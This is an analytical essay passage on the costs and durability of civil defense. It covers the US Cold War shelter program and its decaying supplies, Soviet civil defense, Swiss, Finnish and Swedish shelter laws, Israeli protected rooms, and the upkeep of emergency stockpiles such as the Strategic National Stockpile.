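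From 1951 to 1970 Congress appropriated a total of about $1.7 billion for civil defense. That was less than the $2.35 billion that the Office of Civil Defense had estimated for nationwide fallout protection alone, and much of the money appropriated went to staff, warning systems, research and earlier plans. From 1962 to 1970 civil defense received 0.19% of what Congress appropriated for defense. The program's results therefore reflect funding that never came close to the full amount.

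### What the next life cost

In November 1963 the Office of Civil Defense published cost estimates for four levels of defense meant to be completed by the late 1960s or early 1970s.

| Program | Total federal cost ($ billion) | Cost per person protected | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout protection nationwide | 2.35 | $11.20 | $48 |
| Blast shelters in 100 cities, fallout protection elsewhere | 18.75 | $89.30 | $255 |
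| Missile defense and fallout protection | 20.35 | $96.90 | $266 |
| Missile defense, blast shelters and fallout protection | 36.75 | $175.00 | $371 |

The last column gives averages, which make the more expensive programs look like better value than they were. A government that has already decided on fallout protection needs to know what it would pay for each additional life saved. Dividing each program's total cost by its cost per life gives about 49.0 million lives saved with fallout protection and 73.5 million once blast shelters are included. Blast shelters save the additional 24.5 million people for another $16.4 billion, or about $670 each, which is fourteen times the average for fallout protection.

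The cost also rises steeply within the fallout program. The office split it into a survey of existing buildings, at $4 per life saved, and new shelter space in buildings with other everyday uses, at $103. The steps to a full system of fallout and blast shelters are therefore:

| Step | Added cost ($ billion) | Added lives saved (million) | Cost per added life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find shelter in existing buildings | 0.11 | 27 | $4 |
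| Create new fallout shelter space | 2.24 | 22 | $103 |
| Add blast shelters in 100 cities | 16.40 | 25 | $670 |

The first step is cheap because the walls already exist and the government pays only to find them. In the second, it pays for construction to protect people whom those walls don't. Blast shelters require much stronger construction, and many of the people inside would have survived with fallout protection alone. In the office's scenario of a heavy attack on cities, industry and military targets, 41% of the population was outside the area of physical damage, and another 20% was in a zone where 95% would survive the blast. Blast shelters could add little for either group. Even a shelter built to withstand 30 pounds per square inch, the highest standard in the plan, would fail if it were close enough to an explosion.

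Adding a second defense also saves fewer lives per dollar when it protects the same people as the first. Adding missile defense for 22 cities to the fallout program costs about $650 per extra life saved. Adding blast shelters costs about $670 per extra life saved if the cities have no missile defense and about $730 if they do, because missile defense would already save some of the same people.

All these figures assume an attack that delivers more than 5,000 megatons, 65% of it in explosions at ground level, on a population of 210 million. The planners assumed that 10% of people would not use available shelter and that many others would arrive late or spend too little time in the best-shielded areas. They left out deaths from spreading fires and the incidental blast protection from fallout shelters and ordinary buildings, on the theory that the two omissions cancel out. The figures also assume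 that the attack would not change in response to the shelters, although the same document includes a warning that defending some cities against missiles might lead an enemy to aim at others.

The office had a reason to want low numbers, because it was asking Congress for $190.6 million in new shelter programs and used this table to argue that fallout protection gave the greatest return per dollar. It counted only federal costs, leaving out the storage space that building owners donated and the work local governments did to install the supplies. No nuclear war has tested the estimates. The ranking is more believable than the dollar amounts, because using existing walls would cost less than building new blast shelters under almost any assumptions.

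Later estimates, which GAO published in 1971, show the same general pattern but include an even cheaper way to save lives. Many basements had thick enough walls but too little air for a crowd. Adding portable ventilation kits would raise the program's cost from $995 million to $1,059 million and the number of lives saved from 30 million to 41 million. That is about $6 per extra life, compared with about $500 for subsidized blast protection in the 100 largest cities. The office told GAO that it had never received funds for ventilation devices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over civil defense in 1979, was still asking for the kits in the early 1980s, but Congress gave it no money for them in 1983 or 1984.

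### From found space to working shelter

The survey succeeded in finding space. The next steps were to get each owner's written consent, mark the building and stock it. The Office of Civil Defense and GAO counted spaces at each stage, allowing ten square feet per person.

| Spaces (million) | November 1963 | June 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 104 | 195 |
| Licensed by the owner | 54 | 128 |
| Marked with signs | 54 | 108 |
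| Stocked, at least in part | 26 | 103 |

Even the stocked total overstates the protection, because the spaces were often far from the people who needed them. Major cities had 2.5 spaces per resident, while small towns and rural areas had fewer than 0.4. Most of the city spaces were downtown, in large buildings that an attack on the city might destroy. The 160 million spaces available at the start of 1969 were nominally enough for 71% of the population projected for 1975, but the office estimated that they would shelter 40%.

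The supplies cost $2.42 per shelter space. That bought 10,000 calories of wheat biscuit and candy, containers for 14 quarts of water, medical and sanitation kits, a share of a radiation meter, and transport. Over a two-week stay, this came to about 700 calories and a quart of water a day. In all, the government distributed about 165,000 tons of food and supplies, worth about $122 million.

The United States bought its shelter food before anyone knew how long it would keep. In 1962, the year large-scale stocking began, researchers at the University of Georgia stored samples of crackers, biscuits and bulgur wafers at temperatures from 0 to 100°F, and they added candy about a year later. *Storage Stability of Civil Defense Shelter Rations* (Cecil, 1968) reported the results after five years for the cereals and four for the candy. Over the whole study, 11% of the cans had leaked, another 6% were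 suspect, and the number of leaking cans was still rising. A leak let in air but didn't necessarily make the food inedible.

The government never replaced its original purchase of shelter supplies. Stocking ended once local shelters had received all of them, and in 1972 officials decided to leave marking and stocking until a crisis. *Civil Defense*, a later GAO review (Staats 1977), pointed out that this contradicted the plan to send people to the nearest shelters if an attack came without warning, because there would then be no crisis period in which to stock them. Almost none of the communities the auditors visited had plans for stocking shelters in a crisis.

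By then most of the food had gone rancid, though Staats described it as still edible. Military veterinarians had similarly judged the food safe but poor-tasting in 1975. New York City's inspectors, however, found the crackers unfit for people to eat, Time reported, and the city agreed to pay to dispose of rations from a stock that had cost about $30 million.

Because the supplies legally belonged to local communities, the federal agency didn't know how many shelters still had them. The auditors visited a former naval shipyard in Boston that supposedly had supplies for more than 24,000 people and found none. The city's civil defense director said the Navy had removed them without telling him. Eight Massachusetts communities had promised to inspect their shelters that year, but five of their directors said they didn't do so routinely. The agency had told local directors to remove phenobarbital,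 a barbiturate, from the medical kits and dispose of it because it might be stolen, but some kits still contained it. Nobody had counted the remaining supplies, so no national figure for the shelters' readiness is possible.

The radiation meters fared much better than the food. The federal government paid the full cost of inspecting, repairing and calibrating them, and when the Defense Supply Agency tested samples from around the country in 1974 and 1975, it rated their overall condition as excellent. Meters are easier to maintain than food, but someone also had the money and the duty to maintain them. Local officials were responsible for inspecting the food, but they often had neither the staff nor the interest.

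### A revival on paper

Crisis relocation needed fewer supplies in advance and more planning. In 1977 officials estimated that 134 million people might have to leave about 400 high-risk areas. The receiving areas had about 50 million residents and about 50 million shelter spaces, enough for roughly 27% of the combined population. Planners hoped to find more buildings to use as shelters and to pile earth on the roofs and around the walls of others.

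Local plans were often unusable. Staats compared emergency plans from California, Nevada and New Hampshire with the model texts that state and federal officials had supplied. Communities had copied the model in 533 of 631 plans, about 84%. Many filled in the blanks because federal aid depended on having a plan. Officials in those states put more work into preparing for floods and fires, which they expected to face.

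President Reagan tried to revive the program with a seven-year plan that FEMA priced at $4.2 billion. It included $1.17 billion to restock 259 million shelter spaces, or about $4.50 each. FEMA expected upkeep of the stocks to cost another $114 million a year after 1989, which was nearly a tenth of the purchase price and equal to 77% of the entire 1983 civil defense budget. This suggests how incomplete the 1963 price was, since shelter food has to be replaced whenever it expires.

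Congress gave FEMA nothing for shelter stocks in 1983 or 1984. GAO's 1984 review found that the old signs and supplies had deteriorated too far to be of much use. Federal officials had marked no shelters since 1973, and they estimated that 10% of the signs disappeared or wore out each year. At that rate, about a third of the signs in place in 1973 would have been left by 1984.

Plans for relocating people were further along, but they lagged in the most populated areas. By the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had finished 1,489 of 3,135 basic relocation plans, but had covered only five of the 30 most heavily populated risk areas, which together had 84 million people. States had tended to choose the smaller, easier plans, and FEMA had given priority to areas around missile and bomber bases. By June 1982, 39 communities had rejected key parts of the program, including New York, Houston, San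 Francisco and Seattle. Of the 3,063 emergency operating centers from which officials would direct a response, 2,713 did not meet FEMA's standards.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union spent far more than the United States. Staats reported that it had long-standing evacuation plans, compulsory training from the second grade, and blast-resistant shelters, including some in subway systems. It also required most new industries to build their factories in small and medium-sized towns.

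The CIA, which studied the Soviet civil defense program from 1976 to 1978, estimated that more than 100,000 people worked in it full-time. Hardened command posts had room for about 110,000 officials, practically the whole leadership at every level. Blast shelters could hold at least 10% to 20% of the urban population, including essential workers, so most city dwellers would have had to evacuate.

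The effect of Soviet civil defense therefore depended on warning time. With only a few hours to prepare, the CIA expected well over 100 million Soviet casualties. With a week or more to evacuate the cities and protect the evacuees, it expected casualties in the low tens of millions. American planners had found something similar for their own country. According to Staats, they estimated that an all-out attack would kill 125 million Americans without civil defense, and that existing fallout shelters would save 30 million of them. If 70% of the people in high-risk areas had time to move and then found fallout protection, 100 million people who would otherwise have died would survive.

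Estimates of the Soviet program's cost varied widely. Staats cites sources who put Soviet spending at 8 to 15 times the American level, which would be $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion a year based on the main American agency's 1976 budget of $85 million. The CIA estimated that the main parts of the program cost about 400 million rubles and that duplicating them in the United States would have cost $2 billion. Most of the dollar figure was for staff at American rates of pay, so it doesn't measure the burden on the Soviet Union. Blanchard gives a CIA figure of roughly $3 billion, which may be the same estimate after several years of inflation.

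Analysts disagreed even more about what the money bought. According to Blanchard, some believed the program was extensive enough to undermine deterrence, while others doubted what both governments said about it. Counting shelters and staff could not settle the argument, because most of the expected reduction in casualties came from evacuation. Whether an evacuation would work depended on the weather, the roads, the length of the warning and whether the attacker targeted the evacuees. The CIA estimated that casualties under the same program could range from the low tens of millions, a partial success, to well over 100 million.

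### Were the obstacles political?

Blanchard argues that civil defense could work and that its main problems were "social and political," not technical. He notes that every government study in the period he covered found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. If he is right, the American record shows what happens when hardening is underfunded, but provides little evidence about what hardening could achieve.

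The evidence for cheap fallout protection mostly supports Blanchard. Ventilation kits were simple, and officials expected them to save 11 million people for $64 million, but never got the money. The House voted for shelter payments in 1963, and the bill died six months later although nothing technical had changed. The radiation meters were still working in the mid-1970s because Washington paid for their upkeep. This doesn't prove that the shelters would have saved as many people as the studies predicted. Those studies were calculations, mostly by the departments that ran or wanted the program, and Blanchard worked for FEMA. But the physics of shielding people from fallout was sound, and the program lacked ordinary things such as fans, food, signs and inspectors.

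His claim is weaker for blast protection. The hydrogen bomb ruined the plan of 1951, and BRAVO undermined the evacuation plan that replaced it. Both changes were technical, and they came within about a year of each other. Even an agency that favored civil defense estimated a poor return on blast shelters. By January 1969 the Pentagon saw "no practical way" to hold damage to a nominal level against the attack the Soviet Union could mount in the 1970s, because the Soviets could answer better defenses with more weapons. Even a Congress enthusiastic about civil defense would have had a reasonable case against a large blast-shelter program.

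Some of the political opposition was also strategic. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, partly on the theory that each side was safer if neither could protect its people from retaliation. An effective shelter program would have conflicted with that theory. Kennedy had presented civil defense as insurance and said it could not deter an attack. That left later governments free to decide how much to spend on it, and most spent little.

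Dividing the causes into political and technical helps least in explaining why the supplies decayed. Biscuits go rancid and cans leak for technical reasons, but a government can replace them if it pays for inspection and new stock every year. The American government funded the shelters generously for one year, during a crisis, but they needed money for as long as the threat lasted. Their designers had not found a way to make them cheap to maintain, or useful enough in peacetime that someone would maintain them anyway.

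## Which shelter systems have lasted, and have they saved lives?

Switzerland and Finland came closer to solving that problem. Both put most of their shelters under ordinary buildings, made the builders pay for them, and let people use them as cellars in peacetime. Such a program has no large annual budget to cut, so a legislature has to change the law to stop it.

### A better cellar

Switzerland has required builders to provide shelters since 1963, with the aim of giving every resident a place near home. BABS, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, counts about 370,000 private and public shelters, the smallest for five people and the largest for more than a thousand. A typical one has a reinforced concrete shell, an armored door, an emergency exit, and a ventilator with a filter against chemical, biological and radioactive material. It is also a modest blast shelter, required to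 withstand a blast wave of 1 bar, about half the pressure that the strongest shelters in the American plan of 1963 were meant to take.

In Switzerland, anyone who puts up a residential building in a municipality that is short of shelter places must build, equip and maintain a shelter. If the municipality already has enough places, or a shelter isn't technically feasible, the builder pays a fee of 1,400 francs for each place not built. The cantons, which are like states, collect the fees and spend them mainly on public shelters and renovation. The duty to build normally starts at 38 rooms, or about 25 places, so a shelter adds roughly 35,000 francs to the cost of the smallest building that needs one.

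That estimate is based on a calculation in VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the Swiss defense department's explanation of its new shelter rules. Engineers priced shelters for 25 to 200 people and compared them with normal cellars of the same size. The average difference was 1,400 francs per place, or about $1,570 at the exchange rate of December 2024. Smaller shelters cost more per place. BABS's *Vernehmlassungsverfahren zur Teilrevision der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), a report on the public consultation, shows that not everyone accepted the figure. The homeowners' association wanted a fee of 465 to 930 francs, while the canton of Schwyz thought 2,500 francs was closer to the real cost of a fully equipped place.

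The Swiss price is low because the owner would have dug a cellar anyway and pays only for the thicker concrete, the door and the ventilation. A country that starts late can't count on that saving. The German engineer Norbert Gebbeken estimates that a simple place costs €2,000 and a better one up to €10,000. Covering all of Germany would cost €200 billion to €800 billion, according to his *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie* (2025), and the country has neither the money nor the people to do it quickly. The Swiss and German figures aren't fully comparable, since only the Swiss one subtracts the price of a cellar. That saving is the main advantage of building shelters along with new housing, but protection then grows only as fast as the housing stock, and Switzerland took decades to reach full coverage.

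Private owners paid most of the cost of Switzerland's shelters, at least in later years, but the duty to build them didn't keep the whole cost out of public budgets. In 2006 the country spent 167.4 million francs on building, maintaining and demolishing shelters, of which private owners paid 128.2 million (77%) and the federal government less than 10 million, Swissinfo reports. The total was roughly 20 francs for each of about 8.6 million places. Spending was much higher during the Cold War, at about half a billion francs in 1984, and the government subsidized construction for years, according to Swissinfo's *Civil protection celebrates half century*.

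Swissinfo put the total value of the shelters at 11.8 billion francs in 2006. BABS now estimates that replacing all of Switzerland's protective structures, including command posts, would cost more than 12 billion francs, or about 1,300 per resident. Congress appropriated around $8 per American for civil defense over the two decades to 1970, so even allowing generously for inflation, the Swiss invested many times as much per person.

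The building duty hid this cost from taxpayers, but people who built or bought homes still noticed it. In 2005 a member of parliament, Pierre Kohler, proposed abolishing the duty, arguing that the shelters were useless and made houses too expensive. The government disagreed, citing terrorism, chemical accidents and natural disasters as well as war, according to Swiss Federalism's *Fallout shelters and emergency management in Switzerland*. Norway had repealed its requirement in 1998. The Swiss parliament was debating the question again in 2011 when the Fukushima nuclear accident helped persuade it to keep the shelters, according to WNYC's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*.

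Even so, Switzerland narrowed the duty. It stopped requiring shelters in workplaces in 2004, and from 2012 it generally required them only in larger residential developments. It widened the duty again in January 2026. Extensions and conversions that create new living space now count as new buildings, so their owners have to build shelters or pay instead. Where a municipality has fewer shelter places than residents, its canton can also order shelters in buildings with fewer than 38 rooms.

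### Systems that kept their shelters and one that didn't

Finland also requires shelters in larger buildings and makes the owners responsible for them. Sweden built on a similar scale but stopped adding shelters after the Cold War and only recently began investing in them again. Sweden never intended its shelters to cover everyone, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from the Swedish civil defense agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar.

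| Country | Shelters | Places (million) | Places per 100 residents | Time allowed for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 370,000 | 9.3 | 107 | 5 days |
| Finland | 50,500 | 4.8 | about 85 | 72 hours |
| Sweden | 64,000 | 7 | about 66 | 48 hours |

Germany relied much more on public shelters and had places for only about 3% of its population during the Cold War, according to Gebbeken. It stopped maintaining the public shelters in 2007. He points out that if Germany restored the old capacity, it would immediately have to decide who was allowed in.

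Like the American shelters, the German ones lasted only as long as a government wanted to pay for them. Sweden's survived a long pause in construction because each shelter had an owner who was legally responsible for it and could use the space for something else. But the legal duty to build shelters is probably not the only reason such systems lasted. Switzerland, Sweden and Finland stayed out of Cold War military alliances and had no ally's nuclear weapons to rely on. They may have adopted strict shelter laws, and kept them, because their citizens already took civil defense more seriously.

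Unlike the American program, the Swedish and Swiss systems rely on residents to provide their own supplies. Swedish shelters contain no food that could go rancid, and the civil defense agency tells people to bring their own, along with medicine, warm clothing and toilet paper. BABS expects Swiss residents to keep a week's food and nine liters of water per person at home. Households that regularly eat and replace this food keep it fresh without inspections, and the government doesn't have to replace millions of rations every few years. But this works only for people who have stocked up and can carry their supplies to the shelter.

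### How many would work?

Finland has the best published evidence on the condition of shelters. A 2023 study of 245 inspections found that 91% of shelters offered adequate protection against conventional weapons and 83% against gas and radiation. If the inspected shelters were a random sample, the margin of error would be four or five percentage points. The second figure is probably lower because keeping out gas requires working seals, filters and ventilation, while thick concrete stops bomb fragments even without maintenance.

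Multiplying coverage by readiness, as in the respirator example, gives a rough estimate of how many Finns have a place in a working shelter. It is about 77% of the population against conventional weapons (85% × 91%) and about 71% against gas and radiation. These numbers are high for a program this old, and few American shelters of the 1970s would have come close. But owners have 72 hours to get a shelter ready. A structurally sound shelter full of bicycles and old furniture would be useless in an attack that came without warning, so the share usable today must be lower.

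No comparable figure exists for Switzerland. BABS's *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023), the plan behind the current reforms, gives the 107% coverage in the table but warns that coverage alone doesn't show the shelters' condition. The 107% counts places in shelters that meet the standard and in those that could be renovated to meet it. VBS acknowledges that the federal office has no reliable data on the shelters' age or condition. Five cantons also had fewer places than residents in 2022, with coverage as low as 84%, while regions with many holiday homes usually had a surplus.

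The main worry is age, since most of the structures were 30 to 40 years old in 2023. The concrete should last 80 to 100 years, but the ventilators, filters and rubber seals last about 40. The new rules require owners to replace these components at that age even if they look intact. Several participants in the consultation objected that some of the old parts may still work. VBS replied that inspectors can't tell, because they can't see inside a sealed gas filter, and running a ventilator for a few minutes doesn't show how it would perform in an emergency. BABS had already found that one older type of filter, the GF 300, had to be replaced because it caught airborne particles too poorly, a serious defect in a shelter meant to keep out germs and radioactive dust.

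Replacement is slow. Cantons inspect each shelter at least once every ten years, and if an inspector finds that a shelter is at least 40 years old, the owner has five years to replace the parts. A shelter inspected at 39 might therefore not be inspected again until 49, and could keep its original ventilator until 54. With 370,000 shelters, the cantons have to inspect about 37,000 a year to stay on schedule.

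The inspections do find faults. *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (Reuters, 2024) describes the inspection of a shelter under an apartment block in the village of Bercher. The armored door wouldn't close, and the escape tunnel led to a deep manhole without a ladder. The inspectors declared the shelter unusable and gave the owner a year to fix it or pay for places in a public shelter. Follow-up is less strict in the canton of Bern. Owners there must also repair defects, but officials check the repairs only at the next periodic inspection, according to the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Bern), so an unrepaired defect could go unnoticed for another ten years.

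Switzerland's smallest shelters are the hardest to maintain. Many of those with up to seven places have a hand-cranked ventilator that no one makes any longer. Single-family homes contain about 100,000 of these shelters, and in 2023 Swissinfo reported that the federal government and cantons wanted to phase them out because refitting them wasn't worth the cost. BABS now says it doesn't plan to abolish all small shelters and that cantons should decide case by case. Together, the 100,000 shelters hold at most about 700,000 people. Closing them all would remove more than a quarter of the country's shelters but less than 8% of its places. That could still use up the national surplus, which was about 600,000 places in 2022, unless public shelters made up the difference.

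Some structurally sound shelters also lack equipment. After the Cold War, Swiss planners assumed they would have several years' warning of any war, so they let owners of shelters built before 1987 do without bunks and toilets until the government required them. The new rules require municipalities to equip public shelters, but equipment is still only recommended for most older private shelters.

### The bill for renewal

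A legal duty on builders to provide shelters pays only for construction. When the ventilation has to be replaced forty years later, there may be no building project to absorb the cost. Switzerland planned to cover this with fees from builders who hadn't provided shelters. At the end of 2022 the cantons held about 880 million francs in these funds, or 95 francs for each existing shelter place.

Nobody knows whether that is enough, because nobody knows how many shelters need work. In the consultation, 19 of the 26 cantons doubted or denied that the funds would cover the renewal. VBS pointed out that the cantons had known for years that the shelters would age, yet many had charged less than the maximum fee and some had spent the money on other purposes. But federal rules had also kept the maximum at 800 francs per place since 2012, while construction costs rose. By the time the government raised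 the fee to 1,400 francs, a builder who was allowed to pay it instead of building a shelter was saving at least 600 francs per place.

The higher fee will help slowly, since it brings in money only when someone builds, and many of the old shelters will reach the age limit within the next few years. The existing money is also poorly matched to population. At the end of 2021 Valais had 118 million francs in its funds and Zurich had 102 million, though Zurich has more than four times as many people. Zug had 3 million. According to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), a canton has to pay from its ordinary budget if its fund runs out or it has spent the money on something else. Shelters will then compete with schools and roads for money every year, as the American shelters did.

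The 220 million franc Swiss bunker renewal program often mentioned in news reports will fund about 200 command posts and staging facilities for officials and civil defense crews, not the population's shelters. Renewing each facility costs an average of 1.1 million francs, and the federal government will spread the work over 15 years from 2027. It expects to give up about 600 other facilities of the same age. Some of these could become public shelters, and BABS estimates that converting those built to the 1977 technical standard would cost only 500 to 1,000 francs per place.

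### What happens when the missiles come

Neither the Swiss nor the Finnish shelters have faced a modern attack. Israel's have, but counts of deaths inside and outside them are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were in each place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missiles strike a city of 100,000 and kill ten people, four of them in shelters. If 90,000 people were sheltering, the death rate was 4.4 per 100,000 inside and 60 per 100,000 outside, so people in shelters were about 93% less likely to die. If only 50,000 were sheltering, the same deaths would mean they were only a third less likely to die.

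Iraq's 1991 missile attacks on Israel are weak evidence about whether shelters save lives. Iraq fired about 40 modified Scud missiles, and the explosions killed very few people. But most people were in ordinary rooms sealed with plastic sheeting and tape, because Israeli officials feared poison gas and had told them to go there instead of to basement shelters. Many residents of Tel Aviv had left the city, and some of the missiles broke up in flight or landed where they could do little harm. Some people also died of suffocation because they had put on their gas masks incorrectly.

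Israel responded by requiring a protected room in new homes. The room has reinforced concrete walls, a steel door and a steel shutter over the window, and families use it as a bedroom or study. People at home can reach it in seconds, which is faster than with any other design. As in Switzerland, the buyer pays for it as part of the building.

In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days, killing about 30 people. Air defenses stopped most of the missiles. Most of the dead were reportedly outside a protected space, but some were inside one. In Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, a missile directly hit a protected room in an apartment building and killed people inside. Gebbeken writes that even ordinary bunkers can't protect against direct hits, and the Swiss authorities promise only partial protection against them. Concrete rooms are meant to protect the much larger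 number of people who are near an explosion but not at its center.

Interceptors account for much of the low death toll, so it doesn't show how many lives the protected rooms saved. Comparing people inside and outside the rooms removes that problem, because interceptors protect both groups, but the groups differ in other ways. Homes with a protected room are newer, so the rest of the building is probably stronger too. Those who stay outside may be old or disabled, which makes them more likely to die of any given injury. These differences exaggerate the benefit of the room itself. The comparison could also understate the benefit, for example if people are more careful to take shelter in the cities that receive the most missiles.

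A fairer comparison would be between neighbors who reached a protected room and neighbors who didn't, in the same damaged building and at similar distances from the explosion. If investigators recorded after each strike where everyone had been, a few dozen damaged buildings might be enough for a useful estimate. Without such data, it is reasonable to believe that protected rooms save many people from blast and flying debris, because the physics is simple and people have walked out of them in badly damaged buildings, but the national totals can't show what percentage they save.

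Protection in Israel is also unequal. The requirement applies to new homes, so many people in older apartment blocks have to use a stairwell or run to a public shelter. Arab towns have fewer public shelters than Jewish ones, and many Bedouin villages in the Negev desert have almost none. Switzerland's building requirement also leaves gaps, though less severe ones. BABS finds shortages in places with many old buildings and little new construction. Under such requirements, people in new housing are protected first, while poor people and those in remote areas may wait for decades.

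Ukraine shows what a country can do when it starts preparing shelters after an attack. In 2022 people slept in metro stations and basements, and Kharkiv later built underground schools so that children could return to class. Deep metro stations are very good shelters, but other improvised shelters were much worse. In March 2022 a Russian airstrike destroyed the Mariupol drama theater while hundreds of civilians were sheltering inside. Even the good improvised shelters depended on metros and cellars dug long before the war. There is no reliable count of how many Ukrainians the improvised shelters saved, or of how many more would have survived in purpose-built ones.

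### A shelter thirty minutes away

Swiss planners designed their system for a war that would build up slowly. The authorities would tell each resident which shelter to use, owners would have five days to clear out whatever they had stored there, and people would enter the shelters before the attack began. A shelter could be up to 30 minutes' walk from home, or 60 minutes in difficult terrain. A missile or drone attack might now leave only a few minutes to reach one.

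*Stratégie globale concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025), published by BABS (OFPP in French), draws on the example of Ukraine, where people far from the front keep going to work despite repeated missile attacks. On a working day in peacetime, 29% of Swiss residents commute to a job outside their own municipality, and another 12% work within it. According to the strategy, most commuters couldn't reach their assigned shelters if an attack came during office hours. Even some people at home might not have time, especially in large cities.

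OFPP nevertheless concludes that about 90% of the population can in principle be protected near home. The figure comes from comparing the hours people spend at home with the hours they spend working elsewhere, so it is an average that applies to an attack at a random hour. An attacker who wants casualties can choose a weekday morning, when up to 29% of residents are away from their municipality. OFPP points out that fewer people would commute during a war, but the first strike might come before they had changed their habits.

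Sweden avoids part of this problem by not assigning shelters. The civil defense agency tells people to find the shelters nearest their home, school and workplace, and to use a cellar, garage or metro station if there isn't one. Switzerland now plans something similar for people on the move, using stations, garages and tunnels where possible. Daniel Jordi, deputy director of the federal office, wrote in Zivilschutz Schweiz's *Werterhalt und Weiterentwicklung* (2026) that the office was still working on a preliminary study in early 2026. The government hasn't decided how many of these places to provide or who will pay.

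The new places will protect only against conventional weapons. They will stop fragments, debris and blast, but won't filter out gas or germs. Switzerland decided long ago not to give everyone a mask, because everyone would have a filtered shelter and masks would have been more expensive and required training. VBS confirms that the country has no other protective equipment for the general population. A commuter who couldn't get home during a chemical or biological attack would therefore have neither a filtered shelter nor a mask.

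## What happens to emergency stockpiles between emergencies?

Masks and medicines can reach people wherever they are, so a stockpile could help a Swiss commuter who is too far from a shelter. But an anthrax vaccine expires after four years, while a shelter's concrete lasts for 80 or more. A government with a stockpile has to keep replacing it, often without having used the last batch.

### What it costs to keep stock fresh

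Once a stock is complete, the cost of keeping it is roughly:

yearly cost = purchase price ÷ shelf life + storage

The United States keeps drugs, vaccines and medical supplies for emergencies in its Strategic National Stockpile. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) lists shelf lives of four years for an anthrax vaccine and seven years for an antiviral smallpox pill. Keeping $100 million worth of each product fresh therefore costs $25 million a year for the vaccine and $14 million for the pills, before storage, staff and other non-product costs. Those costs have recently made up about a third of the stockpile's spending, or $1 for every $2 spent on products. If these two products have an average share of them, the yearly totals are about $38 million and $21 million.

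The stockpile sometimes tests old batches with the Food and Drug Administration, which can then extend their expiry dates. If the vaccine turned out to last six years, replacing it would cost $17 million a year instead of $25 million.

The formula also limits how large a stock can grow. The stockpile's regular budget in fiscal year 2022 was $845 million, which left about $563 million for products after other costs. If products last five years on average, that budget can sustain about $2.8 billion of stock, however long the government keeps buying. Once the stock reaches that limit, any new medicine has to displace an old one. Officials told GAO that for many years much of their money had gone to maintaining existing inventory, which left little for new products.

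A reserve can lower its costs through rotation, which means sending its oldest stock to hospitals for everyday use and buying replacements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region keeps 10 million respirators that cost $1 each and last five years, and that it pays $1 million a year for storage.

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators hospitals take each year | 0 | 4 million |
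| Respirators that expire each year | 2 million | 0 |
| Cost of replacing expired stock | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Storage | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Extra handling | $0 | $0.2 million |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

The hospitals pay for the respirators they take, as they would have anyway, and each respirator arrives with half its shelf life left. But if they took only half a million a year, 1.5 million would still expire and the reserve would cost about $2.5 million. Rotation can prevent all waste only if the reserve is no larger than what hospitals normally use over one shelf life, which in this example is 20 million respirators. Rotation also can't help with a product that hospitals don't normally use, such as a smallpox vaccine.

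### Losses before the expiry date

Stock can also spoil early. In 2024 the Public Health Agency of Canada lost more than C$20 million worth of drugs from its national reserve because a freezer door was left ajar. The agency took nine months to produce an action plan. According to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026), the country's auditor general found that the plan left some causes unaddressed, including freezer capacity and temperature monitoring. Duggan and Morrison's *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026) reports that another freezer failure then destroyed C$2 million worth of a treatment for a biological threat.

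Other goods outlast the need for them. In 1970 the United States held $7.3 billion in raw materials in case of a long war. GAO's *Management of Selected Aspects of the Strategic and Critical Stockpile*, published in 1971, found that the country no longer needed three of them, worth $181 million. Synthetics had replaced two of the three, natural fibers for rope and plant extracts for tanning leather. Keeping all three cost $12.5 million a year, including interest on the money tied up in them. Officials admitted that they had kept the stockpile targets for these materials partly because they were already struggling to sell the surplus.

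Stockpile budgets are also easy to divert, because nobody notices the missing stock until an emergency. In 2021 the American health department moved $850 million from the Strategic National Stockpile to a program for unaccompanied migrant children. It later replaced the full amount with pandemic relief funds, which would not have been available in an ordinary year.

The loss of people and contracts is harder to see, because the goods are still in the warehouse. In 2020 about 2,100 of the stockpile's ventilators were out of service after a maintenance contract lapsed and a dispute delayed its replacement. The stockpile had also lost its annual planning reviews. A group of experts from several agencies used to recommend what to buy each year, but the health department began reorganizing the group after 2017, and nobody was then responsible for the reviews. The department skipped those for 2017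 through 2019. Government Executive (2024) reported that GAO also found officials hadn't updated the stockpile's main guidance document since 2014, so it didn't reflect that a different agency had taken over in 2018.

### What the Strategic National Stockpile bought

Congress provided the first $51 million for a medical stockpile in fiscal year 1999, to prepare for biological and chemical attacks. Governments later used the stockpile to respond to hurricanes, influenza, Ebola and Zika. Its regular budget rose from $522 million in 2013 to $845 million in 2022, an increase of about 30% after inflation, and reached about $980 million in 2024.

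Unlike civil defense, the stockpile has usually received at least as much as the president requested, but the requests were too small. Officials told GAO that the stockpile had to compete with the health department's other needs before the request reached Congress. One estimate, attached to the 2022 budget request, put the cost of maintaining existing stock and adding newly developed products at $1.8 billion, about twice what the stockpile got. In July 2021, it still held less of most types of product than experts had recommended in 2016.

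From 2015 to 2021, the department committed $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, not counting pandemic relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of this, about three-quarters, went to products against anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment such as masks and gloves.

This imbalance partly reflects the stockpile's original purpose, since anthrax and smallpox are obvious candidates for an attack. It also exists because the American government is almost the only buyer of some of these products, and their makers might stop production if it skipped a few years of purchases. From 2015 to 2021, the government spent $1.7 billion, or about $240 million a year, on four anthrax and smallpox products that its reviewers had marked as priorities partly to keep the production lines open. It can't easily cut this spending, even when it would rather buy something else.

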